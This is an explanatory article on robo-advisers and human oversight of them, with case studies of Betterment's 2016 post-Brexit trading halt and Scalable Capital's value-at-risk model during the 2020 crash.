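# Robo-adviser opacity and human oversight before a market crisis

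## How robo-advisers work and what their managers must be able to see

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses an algorithm to assign a client a portfolio and then manages it automatically. Most clients are private savers, and most portfolios consist of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on a stock exchange like shares and usually track an index. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, date the first commercial services in the United States, including Betterment and Wealthfront, to about 2008–2012. Robo-advisers appeal to clients largely because of their low fees. The research firm Morningstar (2025) found a median fee of 0.25% of assets a year among large American services, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser.

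The service can be this cheap because nobody at the firm approves individual trades. Staff choose the funds, write the rules and maintain the software, which applies the rules to every account. The managers responsible for a robo-adviser therefore supervise a program. When markets fall, they may have very little time to work out what it is doing and decide whether to stop it, which is harder with some programs than with others.

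### From questionnaire to trades

A new client fills in a questionnaire about finances, goals, time horizon and attitude to loss. The firm's staff write the questions, partly with regulators in mind. Firms must document that their advice suits the client, and a short structured form leaves a record that a supervisor can audit. An algorithm then converts the answers into a risk class. Fidelity Go has eight risk levels and Wealthfront has 20, according to Morningstar. At E-Trade, a client who dislikes the result can move only one step up or down.

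Gamba and colleagues summarise audits of commercial robo-advisers from about 2018 to 2020. The audits found that some of the questions put to clients had no observable effect on their risk class, and that platforms that gave a client the same risk label could recommend substantially different portfolios. The auditors were outsiders, whereas an employee with the scoring table could presumably look up why a client was assigned to a particular class.

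Each risk class has a model portfolio, a ready-made list of funds with a target share for each. (A *portfolio model*, by contrast, is any program that forecasts returns, risk or liquidity, or sets holdings, for a client account or fund.) Model portfolios usually have a fixed split, such as 60% stocks and 40% bonds. Fidelity Go builds its portfolios from six funds and a little cash, while Schwab Intelligent Portfolios uses more than 50 funds.

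Wealthfront (2024) gives an unusually full account of how it arrives at its shares. Its investment team picks the asset classes and then an ETF for each, weighing cost, how closely the fund tracks its index, how easily it trades, and how the issuer lends out the fund's securities. An optimiser then solves this problem for each level of risk:

$$\text{maximise } \mu' w \quad \text{subject to} \quad w'\Sigma w = \sigma^2,\quad w \geq 0,\quad w'\mathbf{1} = 1,\quad w \in W$$

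Here *w* is the list of portfolio shares and *μ* is the expected after-tax return of each asset class. The matrix *Σ* records how much each class varies and how the classes move together, and *σ* is the portfolio's target volatility. The other conditions rule out short selling and borrowing, and *W* contains further limits, such as a maximum share for any one class. For the ten asset classes on Wealthfront's list, the optimiser needs ten expected returns, ten volatilities and 45 correlations, a total of 65 numbers that would fit on one page.

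People still heavily influence those numbers. The method is sensitive to its inputs, and Wealthfront says it tends to produce concentrated and unintuitive portfolios when the inputs are specified naively. Wealthfront therefore blends two sets of expected returns, one implied by the composition of the world market and one from its own statistical model. Commercial choices can also affect portfolios. Morningstar's *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025* (2025) reports that Schwab, whose portfolios hold between 6% and 30% in cash, paid $187 million in 2022 to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC alleged that Schwab earned money by putting clients' cash in affiliated banks, and that this held back clients' results.

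After that the software runs mostly by itself. It mainly rebalances, buying and selling to bring a portfolio back to its target mix. Many services rebalance when a major asset class drifts from its target by a set amount, such as five percentage points. Anyone who has the rule can work out months ahead what price change would trigger a trade and how large the trade would be. For example, a client might have $10,000, with 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund. If bonds hold steady, stocks must fall by about 18.5% before their share reaches 55%. The account is then worth about $8,890, and the program moves roughly $440 from bonds to stocks to restore the 60% share.

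Many services also offer tax-loss selling. The program sells a fund that has dropped below its purchase price and buys a similar one to keep the same market exposure. The client can then set the loss against taxable gains elsewhere. The firm chooses the substitute funds in advance, and Wealthfront's software looks for opportunities daily. Falling prices trigger both routines, so a robo-adviser is likely to trade most heavily on the days when trading is hardest.

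Most services now also let clients talk to a human adviser. These advisers mainly help clients plan for taxes, insurance and retirement. The people who could stop the trading program work elsewhere in the firm, so access to an adviser matters less for oversight than it might seem.

### Rules, learned models and agents

The portfolio models described so far are a first generation that follows fixed rules, and calling them AI would be misleading. Wealthfront describes index funds, diversification and rebalancing as "rules-based strategies", and its client disclosure calls the service discretionary (meaning the firm may trade without asking the client each time), automated and passive. Some of the 65 inputs come from data, but a person wrote the objective and the limits, and a person can read every input and recompute the answer.

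A learned model's behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules a person wrote. One example is a neural network that takes in market prices and outputs portfolio weights. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes newer platforms as increasingly adding machine learning to the older optimisers to forecast risk, adjust allocations and tailor strategies to clients. It distinguishes this analytical use from generative AI, which mainly handles conversation and explanation. The distinction matters when reading marketing material, because a platform can add a chatbot and still manage a fixed 60/40 portfolio by the same rules.

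The newest robo-advisers are AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions, such as placing orders.

Morningstar puts the assets of all American robo-advisers in 2024 at between $634 billion and $754 billion, or about 2% of a retail market of $36.8 trillion. By comparison, Connect Money's *Investment Advisor Industry Reached New Heights in 2025* gives the assets of all SEC-registered advisers as $144.6 trillion at the end of 2024 and $176.8 trillion a year later. Human advisers also use model portfolios, and Morningstar counted more than $943 billion in those supplied by third parties in March 2026.

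Company totals need careful reading because they often include plain savings. Wealthfront held $100.7 billion for more than 1.5 million clients at the end of October 2026, but only $55.2 billion of it was in investment products and the rest was cash, according to MarketBeat's *What Wealthfront (WLTH) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

These totals combine every kind of algorithm, so they don't show what share of the money learned models manage. The best evidence is Morningstar's description of the typical service, with its passive funds and static split, which suggests that fixed rules govern the large majority of robo-adviser money. Wealthfront's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a filing for the quarter to April, lists the company's ability to implement AI in its products among its forward-looking statements. That is legal boilerplate and weak evidence, but it is consistent with Morningstar's description.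 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the brokerage Robinhood's October results call, includes agent trading among 17 new products. The launch shows that agents that trade in client accounts are on sale, but not how much money they control.

Rule-based services can become harder to supervise even without AI. In November 2026 Wealthfront began offering selected clients a "140/40" strategy, in which an account holds shares worth 140% of its value and sells short another 40%. Wealthfront allows neither borrowing nor short selling in its classic portfolios. It is expanding the offering slowly, citing the product's complexity and the need to educate clients.

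### What it takes to step in

A manager can intervene in a portfolio model with an override, which replaces the model's decision, or a halt, which temporarily stops it from trading. Either intervention works only if the manager notices that something is wrong, understands it, has the authority to act, and acts in time.

To notice when the program is trading badly, somebody at the firm has to watch its orders and the prices paid, not just account returns. On a day when portfolios across the country are down 4%, account returns will look much as expected even if the program is buying at terrible prices.

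Suppose a manager is watching and sees the program buying stock funds heavily across all accounts. If stocks really have fallen by 18.5%, the rebalancing rule is working as intended. If a faulty data feed has recorded a fall that never happened, the same orders are a serious error. The manager cannot decide whether to stop the program without knowing why it is buying. An on-screen explanation may not be enough. Gamba and colleagues cite research in which explanations of recommendations sometimes raised robo-adviser users' trust without improving their understanding. Professional supervisors may do better than those users, but they too are at risk of feeling better informed than they are.

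Authority to intervene depends on how the firm is organised. An analyst who has diagnosed the fault cannot intervene that morning if a committee has to meet first. Nor can an engineer who has the necessary password but expects to be fired for using it wrongly.

Timing also matters, because a halt doesn't undo trades that have already gone through. Firms can install a kill switch, a control that immediately cancels a system's open orders and blocks new ones, but someone still has to decide what happens to the accounts afterwards. It helps to have a fallback portfolio, a simple allocation, agreed in advance, that accounts move to or stay in when the model is stopped. Keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve each action before it happens, is unworkable at retail scale. One approval for each of Wealthfront's 1.5 million clients, at ten seconds each, would take more than 4,000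 hours. People can realistically approve rules, limits and large batches of orders.

### Four ways a model can be opaque

Opacity here means that the people responsible for a model cannot tell what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. It has at least four sources, which need different remedies.

A robo-adviser's algorithm may be secret even from the firm that offers it. When Morningstar reviewed the robo-advisers of UBS and Wells Fargo, both ran on a proprietary algorithm from another company, SigFig, so the banks' own staff could see only as much of it as SigFig chose or agreed to show. In principle, a bank can solve this by requiring access in its contract.

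The model may be too complex to follow, in which case more access to it won't help much. A neural network with millions of parameters might cut an account's stock holding from 60% to 35% overnight, and its builders might be unable to explain why, even though they can see every parameter.

The running system may differ from its documents. A manual may give a rebalancing threshold of five percentage points long after an engineer has changed the live setting to two. A manager who relies on that manual may be worse off than one who knows nothing, because they will be confident in the wrong figure. The defence is change control, the procedure by which a firm reviews, approves and records changes to a live model.

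Finally, the danger may lie in other firms' models. A manager can know every rule in a program and still be surprised when dozens of rivals, whose models produced similar portfolios, sell the same funds on the same afternoon. This overlap is called crowding, and a manager cannot detect it by inspecting the firm's own code.

Complexity is the only one of the four found mainly in learned models and agents. A plain rule-based service can have the other three, so the record of such services is useful evidence about oversight even though they contain no AI.

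### Why calm data mislead

Market stress is a period of sharp price falls, high volatility and costly or difficult trading. Portfolio models tend to do worst in these periods, partly because the optimiser treats *Σ* in the formula above (the table of volatilities and correlations) as known. In practice, people estimate *Σ* from past data, which come mostly from calm markets, or make assumptions about it.

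Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that stocks have an annual volatility of 15% and bonds 5%, with a correlation of −0.2, so that bonds tend to rise a little when stocks fall. A portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds then has a volatility of about 8.8%. If a crisis raises stock volatility to 45% and bond volatility to 10%, and the correlation rises to +0.5 as investors sell everything at once, the portfolio's volatility reaches about 29%, more than three times the level the client accepted. Most of the increase comes from the stocks; with the old correlation, the portfolio's volatility would still be about 26.5%. Any risk measure based on the calm estimates will be wrong by a similar factor, including value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a set probability. Wealthfront concedes that its theoretical framework has limitations, "especially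 in the area of extreme downside scenarios".

Learned models also have few crises to learn from. Twenty years of daily prices contain about 5,000 trading days but only a handful of crises, and those crises differ from one another. A model can fit the ordinary days very well by relying on a pattern that fails in a panic, such as prices recovering soon after a dip. If the test data are calm too, its test results will look excellent. A fixed rule can rest on the same bad assumption, but a reader can at least find the assumption in the rule.

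A model updated with fresh data can still be slow to reflect a crisis. Suppose a program estimates daily volatility from the last 750 trading days, weighting each day equally, and the market has been moving by about 1% a day. After ten days of 4% moves, the program's estimate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, so a manager relying on it to spot a crisis would see almost no change.

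## Betterment's trading halt after the Brexit vote in 2016

On Friday 24 June 2016, the morning after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, the American robo-adviser Betterment kept its trading program idle for more than two hours after the stock market opened. The firm then managed $4.8 billion, according to Reuters, and Wall Street was heading for its largest fall in ten months. The program applied fixed rules that the staff running it understood, and they could stop it when they chose. People argued about whether the staff had judged the market correctly, and whether they should have made that decision for clients who knew nothing about it.

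### How the halt came about

American Banker published the fullest account, based mostly on information from Betterment's spokesman, Joe Ziemer. Overnight, staff watched American index futures and then the European markets, which opened at 3 a.m. New York time, and concluded that the American opening would be rough. Betterment already did not trade during the first 30 minutes of each day, so they extended that wait.

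They then watched the ETFs in clients' portfolios for signs that trading had settled. They checked the bid-ask spread (the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices), whether the usual market makers (dealers who continuously quote both prices) had returned, and whether prices had stopped swinging sharply. At about 11:45 they decided conditions were roughly normal and restarted the program, which worked through all the outstanding orders. Most press reports put the halt at two and a half hours, from 9:30 to noon, but the first half hour was routine, so the extra delay was closer to an hour and three quarters.

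Betterment gave cost as its reason, since anyone who trades at a wide spread gets a worse price. In ThinkAdvisor's *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016), Ziemer cited the firm's duty to seek best execution, meaning the most favourable terms reasonably available. He also pointed to the disorder of August 2015, when many ETFs briefly traded well below the value of the shares they held. Market makers normally prevent this by buying a fund when it is cheap and selling its holdings. If many of those holdings have not yet opened for trading, market makers cannot value the fund reliably, so they protect themselves by quoting poor prices or none. The InvestmentNews editorial *Let's not make a volatile situation worse* suggested that regulators consider delaying ETF trading until the underlying securities are open.

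Ziemer said the half-hour rule had let clients avoid the August 2015 crash completely. That is a good argument for the rule but a weaker one for the longer halt in June 2016, since by his account half an hour had been enough the year before.

### What waiting costs and saves

Suppose a client wants to sell $50,000 of a stock ETF, or 500 shares at $100, the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices. On a normal day the spread between those prices is 2 cents, so the client receives $99.99 a share and loses $5 to the spread. At a disorderly opening the spread is $1, so the client receives $99.50 a share and loses $250. If the client waits until 11:45 and the spread returns to 2 cents, the result depends on how the share price has changed in the meantime.

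| Invented case | Midpoint price at sale | Client receives | Difference from selling at the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at the open, $1 spread | $100.00 | $49,750 | – |
| Waits, price unchanged | $100.00 | $49,995 | +$245 |
| Waits, price falls 0.49% | $99.51 | $49,750 | 0 |
| Waits, price falls 2% | $98.00 | $48,995 | −$755 |
| Waits, price rises 2% | $102.00 | $50,995 | +$1,245 |

If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, waiting gains the client $245 on average but exposes them to a much larger possible gain or loss. On a day when a 3% move is typical, and if movement is spread evenly over trading hours, a move of about 1.8% between 9:30 and 11:45 would be normal. On this sale, that is nearly $900 in either direction. A long-term saver might reasonably accept that risk, but a client who needs the money for a house next week placed the order to get rid of it.

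Delaying the program's own trades is easier to justify. The rebalancing order in the previous section moves about $440 from bonds to stocks at a time the client did not choose. If both funds had spreads this wide, the order would lose about $2.20 on each side, compared with about four cents normally. Nobody is waiting for the proceeds, so a few hours' delay does little harm to any one account.

A halt can also cause trouble when it ends, because orders pile up during it. Betterment's *Inside the investing kitchen, part 3*, a company article about its trading desk, describes a hypothetical in which clients want $20 million of a security that trades only $10 million a day. Buying it all without regard to the wider market could push up the price. Betterment was much smaller in 2016, and its funds were probably liquid enough to absorb the backlog, but a larger firm would have to plan its restart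 carefully.

A halt that continues after spreads have recovered exposes clients to the risk of waiting and saves them nothing. Michael Kitces, a financial planner whose XY Planning Network had a partnership with Betterment, suspected that this had happened. He told American Banker that most of the sell-off came in the first 30 minutes and that the market was flat afterwards. If he was right, the extra delay probably cost clients little, because prices hardly moved while they waited, but it may not have saved them much either. Ziemer listed the signs that staff had watched but gave no figures for them, and Betterment did not say how volatile the market would have to be for it to halt trading again.

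### A disputed judgement

Betterment's competitors kept trading. Wealthfront considered trading orderly. InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016) reports that Mike Sha, the chief executive of SigFig, said a firm should halt when trades are executing badly, and that on 24 June they were not. It also reports that FutureAdvisor, another robo-adviser, called the day "business as usual" while its human traders closely watched the algorithm's recommendations. The fund company Vanguard also kept its advice service running, although calls were 70% above its forecast for the day.

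CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016), a commentary from the professional body for investment analysts, points out that Betterment had never suspended trading before, even on days that were about as volatile or perhaps more so. That record is harder to dismiss than criticism from rivals, who have an obvious interest in making Betterment look nervous.

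Part of the trouble was that the halt had two different justifications. One was that wide spreads made trading expensive, and the other was that a halt protects clients from panic selling. Lex Sokolin of Vanare, a competing wealth-software firm, defended the halt on the second ground, provided that Betterment disclosed the practice. Betterment's chief executive, Jon Stein, cited both volatility and bad execution when he explained the decision on CNBC. The hosts asked whether the firm should then also stop clients from buying into a surging market at the open.

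The two reasons lead to different rules for reopening. A firm worried about execution can restart as soon as spreads are normal, however far prices have fallen, but one worried about panic has no clear point at which to restart, because clients may be most frightened while the market is still falling in an orderly way. Hatzakis (2016), in *What Betterment's Trading Halt After Brexit Teaches About Robo Advisors*, quotes the securities expert Barry Bernstein asking when Betterment would have reopened if the market had kept falling. The signs Ziemer listed suggest that the firm would have decided based on execution, but it had not told clients that rule beforehand.

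### What clients had agreed to

Betterment defended the halt by arguing that clients had hired it to make such decisions. Its service is discretionary, and Ziemer complained that people were treating the firm as a day-trading platform. He said human advisers delay trades all the time.

The client agreement supported him, though not as clearly as it could have. It did not guarantee access to the website and account management at all times, and it warned that access might be limited during "periods of market volatility, peak demand, systems upgrades, maintenance or for other reasons". According to InvestmentNews, the firm could suspend access with or without notice. An undated agreement for advisers, in Law Insider's *Common use of Access Interruptions Clause in Contracts*, adds that Betterment is not liable for resulting losses. But that version lists volatility alongside hardware failure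 and internet outages, so a client could easily read it as a warning that the website might crash rather than permission for staff to hold back a sale. The agreement also named no conditions for starting or ending a halt.

Betterment's discretion to halt trading was easier to justify for private savers than for the financial advisers who managed clients' accounts on its platform. Aaron Klein, who headed the risk-analysis firm Riskalyze, thought the halt was defensible for savers because Betterment was their adviser. The financial advisers had hired Betterment to carry out their instructions, and the halt took the decision away from them. Kitces said he had spoken to dozens of upset advisers, who could be left explaining to a client why a direct order to sell had not been carried out. Others were content, including Pam Horack, an adviser in South Carolina, who thought in hindsight that the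 halt was a good move.

CFA Institute asked readers of its newsletter whether advisers should ever limit clients' trading without permission. Of the 644 who replied, 66% said never, 19% would allow it when the adviser believed it was in the client's interest, and 15% would allow it in extraordinary situations. The poll is weak evidence about Betterment because it covered only cases where clients had given no explicit authorisation, and the dispute over Betterment was about whether its client agreement had authorised the halt.

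Kitces also complained that only Betterment fully understood its criteria for halting trading. The human intervention was therefore less transparent to clients and their advisers than the software. An outsider who knew the rebalancing rule could work out when the program would trade, but had no comparable way to predict when the staff would stop it.

### The duty to tell clients

Betterment e-mailed a short note about the halt to the 252 advisory firms on its platform, and sent a fuller one after the XY Planning Network asked for details. It did not notify private savers who dealt with it directly. Ziemer said this was because they relied on the firm for day-to-day investment decisions. That is a fair reason for not asking their permission, but it hardly explains why the firm couldn't tell them their orders would be delayed.

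The Massachusetts securities regulator took up this unequal treatment. It wrote to Betterment on 6 July, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment Played Favorites With Clients After Brexit Vote* (2016). Betterment replied on 27 July that the same trading practices had applied to every client on the day of the halt, but confirmed that only the advisory firms had received notifications. On 14 September the regulator answered that this unequal access to information created a presumption of preferential treatment. It asked Betterment to amend its communication practices and send a copy by 30 September, but did not ask the firm to give up halts.

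Lawyers and academics disagreed about whether Betterment had breached a duty. In Financial Planning's *Regulators scrutinize Betterment after trading delay*, Brian Hamburger argued that Betterment had broken no rule. His consultancy had Betterment as a client but did not represent it in this matter. He said that the advisers were professional intermediaries and that a firm may give people information according to their ability to use it. Ron Rhoades, a professor at Western Kentucky University, thought that Betterment had breached its fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in clients' interests, because some clients indirectly received more information than others. He doubted that the breach had harmed anyone, since a message to every client would probably not have changed the outcome.

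Rhoades is probably right about that day, given how short the halt was. Notice matters more when a halt is long or prices keep moving, because a client who knows a sale is on hold can find cash elsewhere or warn whoever expects the money. Notice also spares clients from guessing whether the website has failed. The message has to tell clients that the firm has paused trading, whether the pause affects their own orders, and when to expect more news, but it need not predict when trading will resume.

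Stein conceded that the firm needed to communicate better and said it was considering notices in its app and by e-mail. By September Betterment was also finalising a memo on its trading policies. In 2023 the SEC found that Betterment had failed to tell clients about certain changes to their advisory contracts, and had misstated or omitted important information about its tax-loss selling service between 2016 and 2019. The service had scanned accounts every other trading day, while some of the firm's materials described the scans as daily. Betterment settled for $9 million without admitting or denying the findings.

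### Betterment's practice since

In February 2017, eight months after the halt, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers. It suggested that firms consider describing when they might override the algorithm, such as by halting trading in stressed markets. The law firm Morgan Lewis reprints the text in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of regulatory documents.

In the client brochure it files with the SEC, Betterment (2026) now discloses that it generally places no orders in roughly the first half hour of a session, or for 15 to 30 minutes on either side of a scheduled Federal Reserve interest-rate announcement. It tells clients who want to control what time of day they trade not to use the service. It still reserves the right to delay trading in certain circumstances.

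Betterment also has narrower controls that can limit some trading without a full halt. Its orders now carry a price limit, which should prevent trades at prices far worse than expected. When its trading in a fund grows large relative to the fund's usual daily volume, Betterment can briefly hold back the program's own orders, such as rebalancing, while deposits and withdrawals continue. It may also postpone rebalancing and tax-loss selling on days of extreme market conditions. In the invented example, these controls would delay the $440 rebalancing order but let the $50,000 sale proceed, whereas the 2016 halt stopped both.

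In April 2025, when new American tariffs caused weeks of sharp price swings, Betterment's trading staff monitored the system, cleared bottlenecks and sometimes called in engineers. According to the company, the program kept trading and used brief price falls to realise tens of millions of dollars in tax losses for clients.

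## Scalable Capital's risk model in the crash of 2020

The German robo-adviser Scalable Capital let its program trade during the crash of February and March 2020, whereas Betterment's staff had held back a program one morning in 2016 because they distrusted the market. Scalable Capital's program followed its design, selling shares after they had fallen and then missing much of the recovery. In a test with real money, an account at the firm lost 18.5% between January and April 2020, compared with 7.4% for the average service in the test and 7.3% for the benchmark.

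Helms, Hölscher and Nelde (2021), in *Automated investment management*, list Scalable as the largest of five German services, with €2.2 billion in Germany and another €1.74 billion in the United Kingdom in February 2020.

### Fixing the risk instead of the mix

Most robo-advisers hold the mix of assets steady and let the risk vary with the market, but Scalable Capital changed the mix to hold the risk steady. Its white paper on the investment process (Scalable Capital, 2018) says each client has one of 23 value-at-risk limits, from 3% to 25% in steps of one percentage point, set at 95% probability over one year. A client in category 12 accepts that the portfolio will lose more than 12% in about one year out of 20. The limit applies to the loss at the end of the year. It does not cap losses during the year, or the size of the loss in a year when the limit is exceeded.

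The program forecasts a portfolio's VaR by simulating up to 10,000 versions of the coming year from past market data and finding the loss that only 5% of them exceed. If that figure is about to exceed the client's limit, an optimiser moves the account into safer funds. If markets calm down and the figure leaves room below the limit, the optimiser buys riskier ones. It seeks the highest expected return within the limit, after deducting trading costs and a penalty for deviating too far from market weights.

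Scalable works this way because risk is easier to forecast than returns. It examined weekly figures for the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2015 and found that past price changes were almost no help in predicting whether the index would rise or fall next. The size of the changes was much more predictable, since turbulent weeks tend to follow turbulent weeks.

People wrote the objective and the limits, so the service is still rule-based, but it relies heavily on statistical estimates. Its trades depend on thousands of simulations, which makes them much harder to predict from outside than those of a fixed 60/40 portfolio. The firm optimises each account separately, so two clients in the same category can hold slightly different portfolios.

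### How a risk target can sell low and buy high

A simplified example shows the basic mechanism. It is not the firm's own model. Suppose an account holds only shares and cash, cash keeps its value, and yearly share returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. In such a distribution, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. If *w* is the fraction of the account in equities and *σ* is their annual volatility, the account's VaR is 1.645 × *w* × *σ*. Setting this equal to the client's target *L* gives:

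$$w = \frac{L}{1.645\,\sigma}$$

With a target of 15%, the account can hold about 61% in equities when volatility is 15%, but only 23% when volatility is 40%.

Suppose the program estimates *σ* from the last 60 trading days, weighted equally. Shares initially move about 0.94% a day, equivalent to annual volatility of 15%. They then fall 30% in 20 days, with daily moves of 4%. Over the next 20 days they partly recover, with daily moves of 2%, and then return to their old price in calm trading. The table compares an account that follows the VaR rule with one that rebalances to 61% equities at each trade. Both start at 100 and trade only on the days shown, at no cost.

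| Trading day | Share price | Estimated volatility | Equities under the VaR rule | Value of VaR account | Value of fixed-mix account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15% | 61% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 85 | 29% | 31% | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 20 | 70 | 39% | 24% | 85.9 | 81.1 |
| 40 | 80 | 42% | 22% | 88.8 | 88.2 |
| 80 | 95 | 22% | 41% | 92.4 | 98.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 15% | 61% | 94.4 | 101.4 |

The VaR rule helps when shares are at their lowest, leaving its account worth almost five points more. Shares end at their starting level, but the client is still down 5.6% because the account held 61% in equities for the first half of the fall and less than a quarter for much of the recovery.

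In the day 40 row, estimated volatility is higher than it was at the market's low, even though the market has been calming down for a month. This is because the 60-day window still includes the crash but no longer includes some of the calm days before it. A shorter window would make the program sell and buy back sooner, but it would also make it sell during many brief scares that don't turn into crashes.

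If shares had kept falling after day 20, from 70 to 50, the VaR account would have been worth about 80 and the fixed-mix account about 67. Whether the rule helps therefore depends heavily on how long the fall lasts.

### Selling late and staying out

Scalable's portfolio held just over 60% in equities before the crash. The program began selling two weeks after the first correction. The American market had its worst week in over a decade at the end of February, so the sales probably started around the second week of March, when much of the damage was done. When the firm discussed the episode in an interview, it had still not significantly raised the equity share.

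Some of this delay was deliberate. According to the white paper, the program does not respond to every daily change in estimated risk, because markets often absorb a shock quickly and trading on it would be wasteful. It is designed to distinguish temporary increases in risk from lasting ones. In March 2020, the program waited while prices fell, classified the increase in risk as lasting, and sold shortly before prices began to recover.

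The forecast may have been accurate. Share prices moved violently in late March and April, as a high volatility estimate implies, but many of the moves were upwards. According to the firm's own analysis of the Dow, its method could not distinguish rises from falls.

### Which account was tested, and was the comparison fair?

The real-money test came from the German comparison site Brokervergleich. Its interpretation depends on which of the 23 risk categories the account was in. *Wertsicherungsstrategien im Vergleich*, a white paper from the competitor Evergreen, cites the test as its source for the largest fall in a VaR 20 portfolio, which suggests that the account was in category 20.

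Scalable has not published returns for the calendar year 2020, but it has published them for years ending on 31 March. Scalable Capital's *Dynamisches Risikomanagement (VaR)* (2024) gives the results after costs of a typical account in each category, calculated from daily median returns. The last column below combines the two years.

| Risk category | Year to March 2020 | Year to March 2021 | Both years |
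|---|---|---|---|
| VaR 10 | −5.8% | +10.3% | +3.9% |
| VaR 15 | −12.8% | +15.0% | +0.3% |
| VaR 20 | −15.8% | +18.9% | +0.1% |
| VaR 25 | −16.0% | +22.2% | +2.6% |

These figures make it very unlikely that the test used a cautious account. To lose 18.5% from January and still end the year to March only 5.8% down, a VaR 10 account would have had to gain over 15% in the last nine months of 2019 (assuming that April 2020 changed little). Alby (2021), a client who has reviewed the service on his blog for years, reports that his VaR 10 account gained 13.4% in the whole of 2019. A VaR 15 account would have needed a gain of about 7%, which is plausible, and VaR 20 is possible too. The 60% equity share also suggests a riskier account, since the firm told Alby in 2017 that VaR 10 portfolios had held 23% in equities on average.

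So the account was probably in the middle or upper part of the range, and comparing it with the average service may have been somewhat unfair to Scalable. But that can't explain most of the gap. If the other services held half their money in equities, their average loss of 7.4% would scale up to about 9% at a 60% equity share. By the same rough calculation, even an account entirely in equities would have lost only about 15%.

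The test's end date also worked against Scalable. By the end of April, shares had regained part of their losses, which helped services that were still invested. Scalable would have compared better if the test had stopped at the March low, though April's returns mattered to its clients too. Helms and colleagues consider Brokervergleich's reliability questionable, and a single account is a small sample. Still, the losses in Scalable's own returns are large enough to make the result believable.

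I would be less confident in the 30% peak-to-trough loss that Evergreen cites.

World shares fell by about 34% at worst, so an account with 60% in shares would have lost roughly 20% of its value from them. The other 40% of the account would have had to fall by about a quarter for the total loss to reach about 30%.

Sources also conflict on the full year. Evergreen gives a return of −0.4% for VaR 20 in 2020, while Alby's account in that category lost 10.45%. Scalable's figures fit Alby's number much better. A typical VaR 20 account gained 0.1% over the 24 months to March 2021. A 0.4% loss in 2020 would imply a gain of only about 0.5% in the other twelve months, while a 10.45% loss would imply a gain of about 12%. Alby's account made 14.26% in 2019 and 4.59% in the first part of 2021, so only the 12% gain is credible. Evergreen had no motive to flatter a rival and probably made an innocent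 mistake, but the conflict can't be resolved without a calendar-year figure from Scalable.

In the two-year column, VaR 10 and VaR 25 both did better than the categories between them, and VaR 19 did worst, losing about 0.4%. One likely explanation is that low-risk accounts had few shares to sell, while the highest-risk accounts had limits high enough to keep more of theirs. The accounts in between may have had to sell the most at bad prices.

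### What other services did

Fixed-mix services had a simpler task because their rules call for buying more shares when prices fall, as in the last column of the worked example. But InvestmentNews' *How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off* (2020) reports that the research firm Backend Benchmarking, which holds accounts at the leading American services, saw very little rebalancing in the last week of February. Its head of research, David Goldstone, thought managers might be waiting for volatility to fall. Most of the portfolios performed similarly. A fixed mix can still lose a lot of money. Fonds professionell's *Die digitale Konkurrenz wächst* (2020) describes a balanced portfolio at an Austrian robo-adviser that lost about 11% between 20 February and 30 April.

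The Danish bank Saxo ran a portfolio model that, like Scalable's, had to stay within a risk budget. It sold its equities much earlier than Scalable's did but still missed the rebound. Garnry (2020), in *Stronghold EUR update*, explains that the model had cut equities to zero in February. Its bonds became the problem in March, and on the 16th it sold all its investment-grade corporate bonds and most of its inflation-linked bonds, although dealers' spreads had already widened sharply. The spread on the inflation-linked fund peaked at an average of 3.1%, and the corporate bond fund at one point traded 5.7% below the reported value of its holdings.

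Saxo's staff saw all this and chose to accept those costs rather than exceed the risk budget. On 18 March, when nearly every asset was falling together, they adjusted the model by adding very short-term government bonds with a maximum weight of 20%. Without these bonds the model could not have met its target, a situation that had never come up in Saxo's simulations of 2008. The portfolio held no global shares when they then rebounded by 18%. It lost 6.5% in March, compared with 3.7% for a benchmark that kept 35% in global shares and rebalanced every quarter.

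Saxo avoided Scalable's late sale of shares but ended up with much the same result, because it had no quick way to buy back in. Evergreen's own fund apparently did. The fund trades futures to imitate the payoffs of options, which means adjusting its holdings as prices move. By Evergreen's account, it cut equities from over 80% to just under 20% early in the crash, rebuilt them gradually, and gained 6.4% over the year with a worst fall of 13%. World shares gained 7.0%. Evergreen is describing its own product in a year that suited it, and the fund could have done worse if the market had swung back and forth for longer. Still, the result suggests that selling in a crash need not be ruinous if the fund buys back promptly.

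### The firm's defence and later changes

Scalable had set out its main defence two years earlier in its white paper, which cites a study by Moreira and Muir (2017) of American shares from 1926 to 2015. In the study, a strategy of cutting holdings when volatility was high earned about two percentage points a year more than holding throughout. It also earned a better return for the risk taken in 16 of 20 other countries. Ninety years is a far better sample than one spring, so judging the method on 2020 alone ignores most of the evidence. But the average advantage includes long crises in which selling late still helped, so it is little comfort to a client who was invested during a short one.

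A post on Alby's blog defending the method also argues that the service's value can only be judged over several market cycles, and that clients should expect it to lag behind shares in a boom because its main purpose is to limit losses. This reasoning is less convincing as an excuse for large losses in a crash than for weak returns in good years.

Scalable could add that it kept its promise, since the typical account in each of the 23 categories stayed within its VaR limit in the year to March 2020. That may not have reassured clients much if their balances had fallen from a February peak, but the limit never covered losses measured from a peak.

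In the year to March 2023, a quieter period than the 2020 crash, the typical account in every category from 3 to 9 lost more than its limit. VaR 3, the most cautious category, lost 7.6%, having also exceeded its limit the year before. Such losses were not unusual for a cautious portfolio, since BlackRock's conservative benchmark lost 8.7% in the same year, but clients who had chosen a 3% limit should have expected to exceed it only about once in 20 years.

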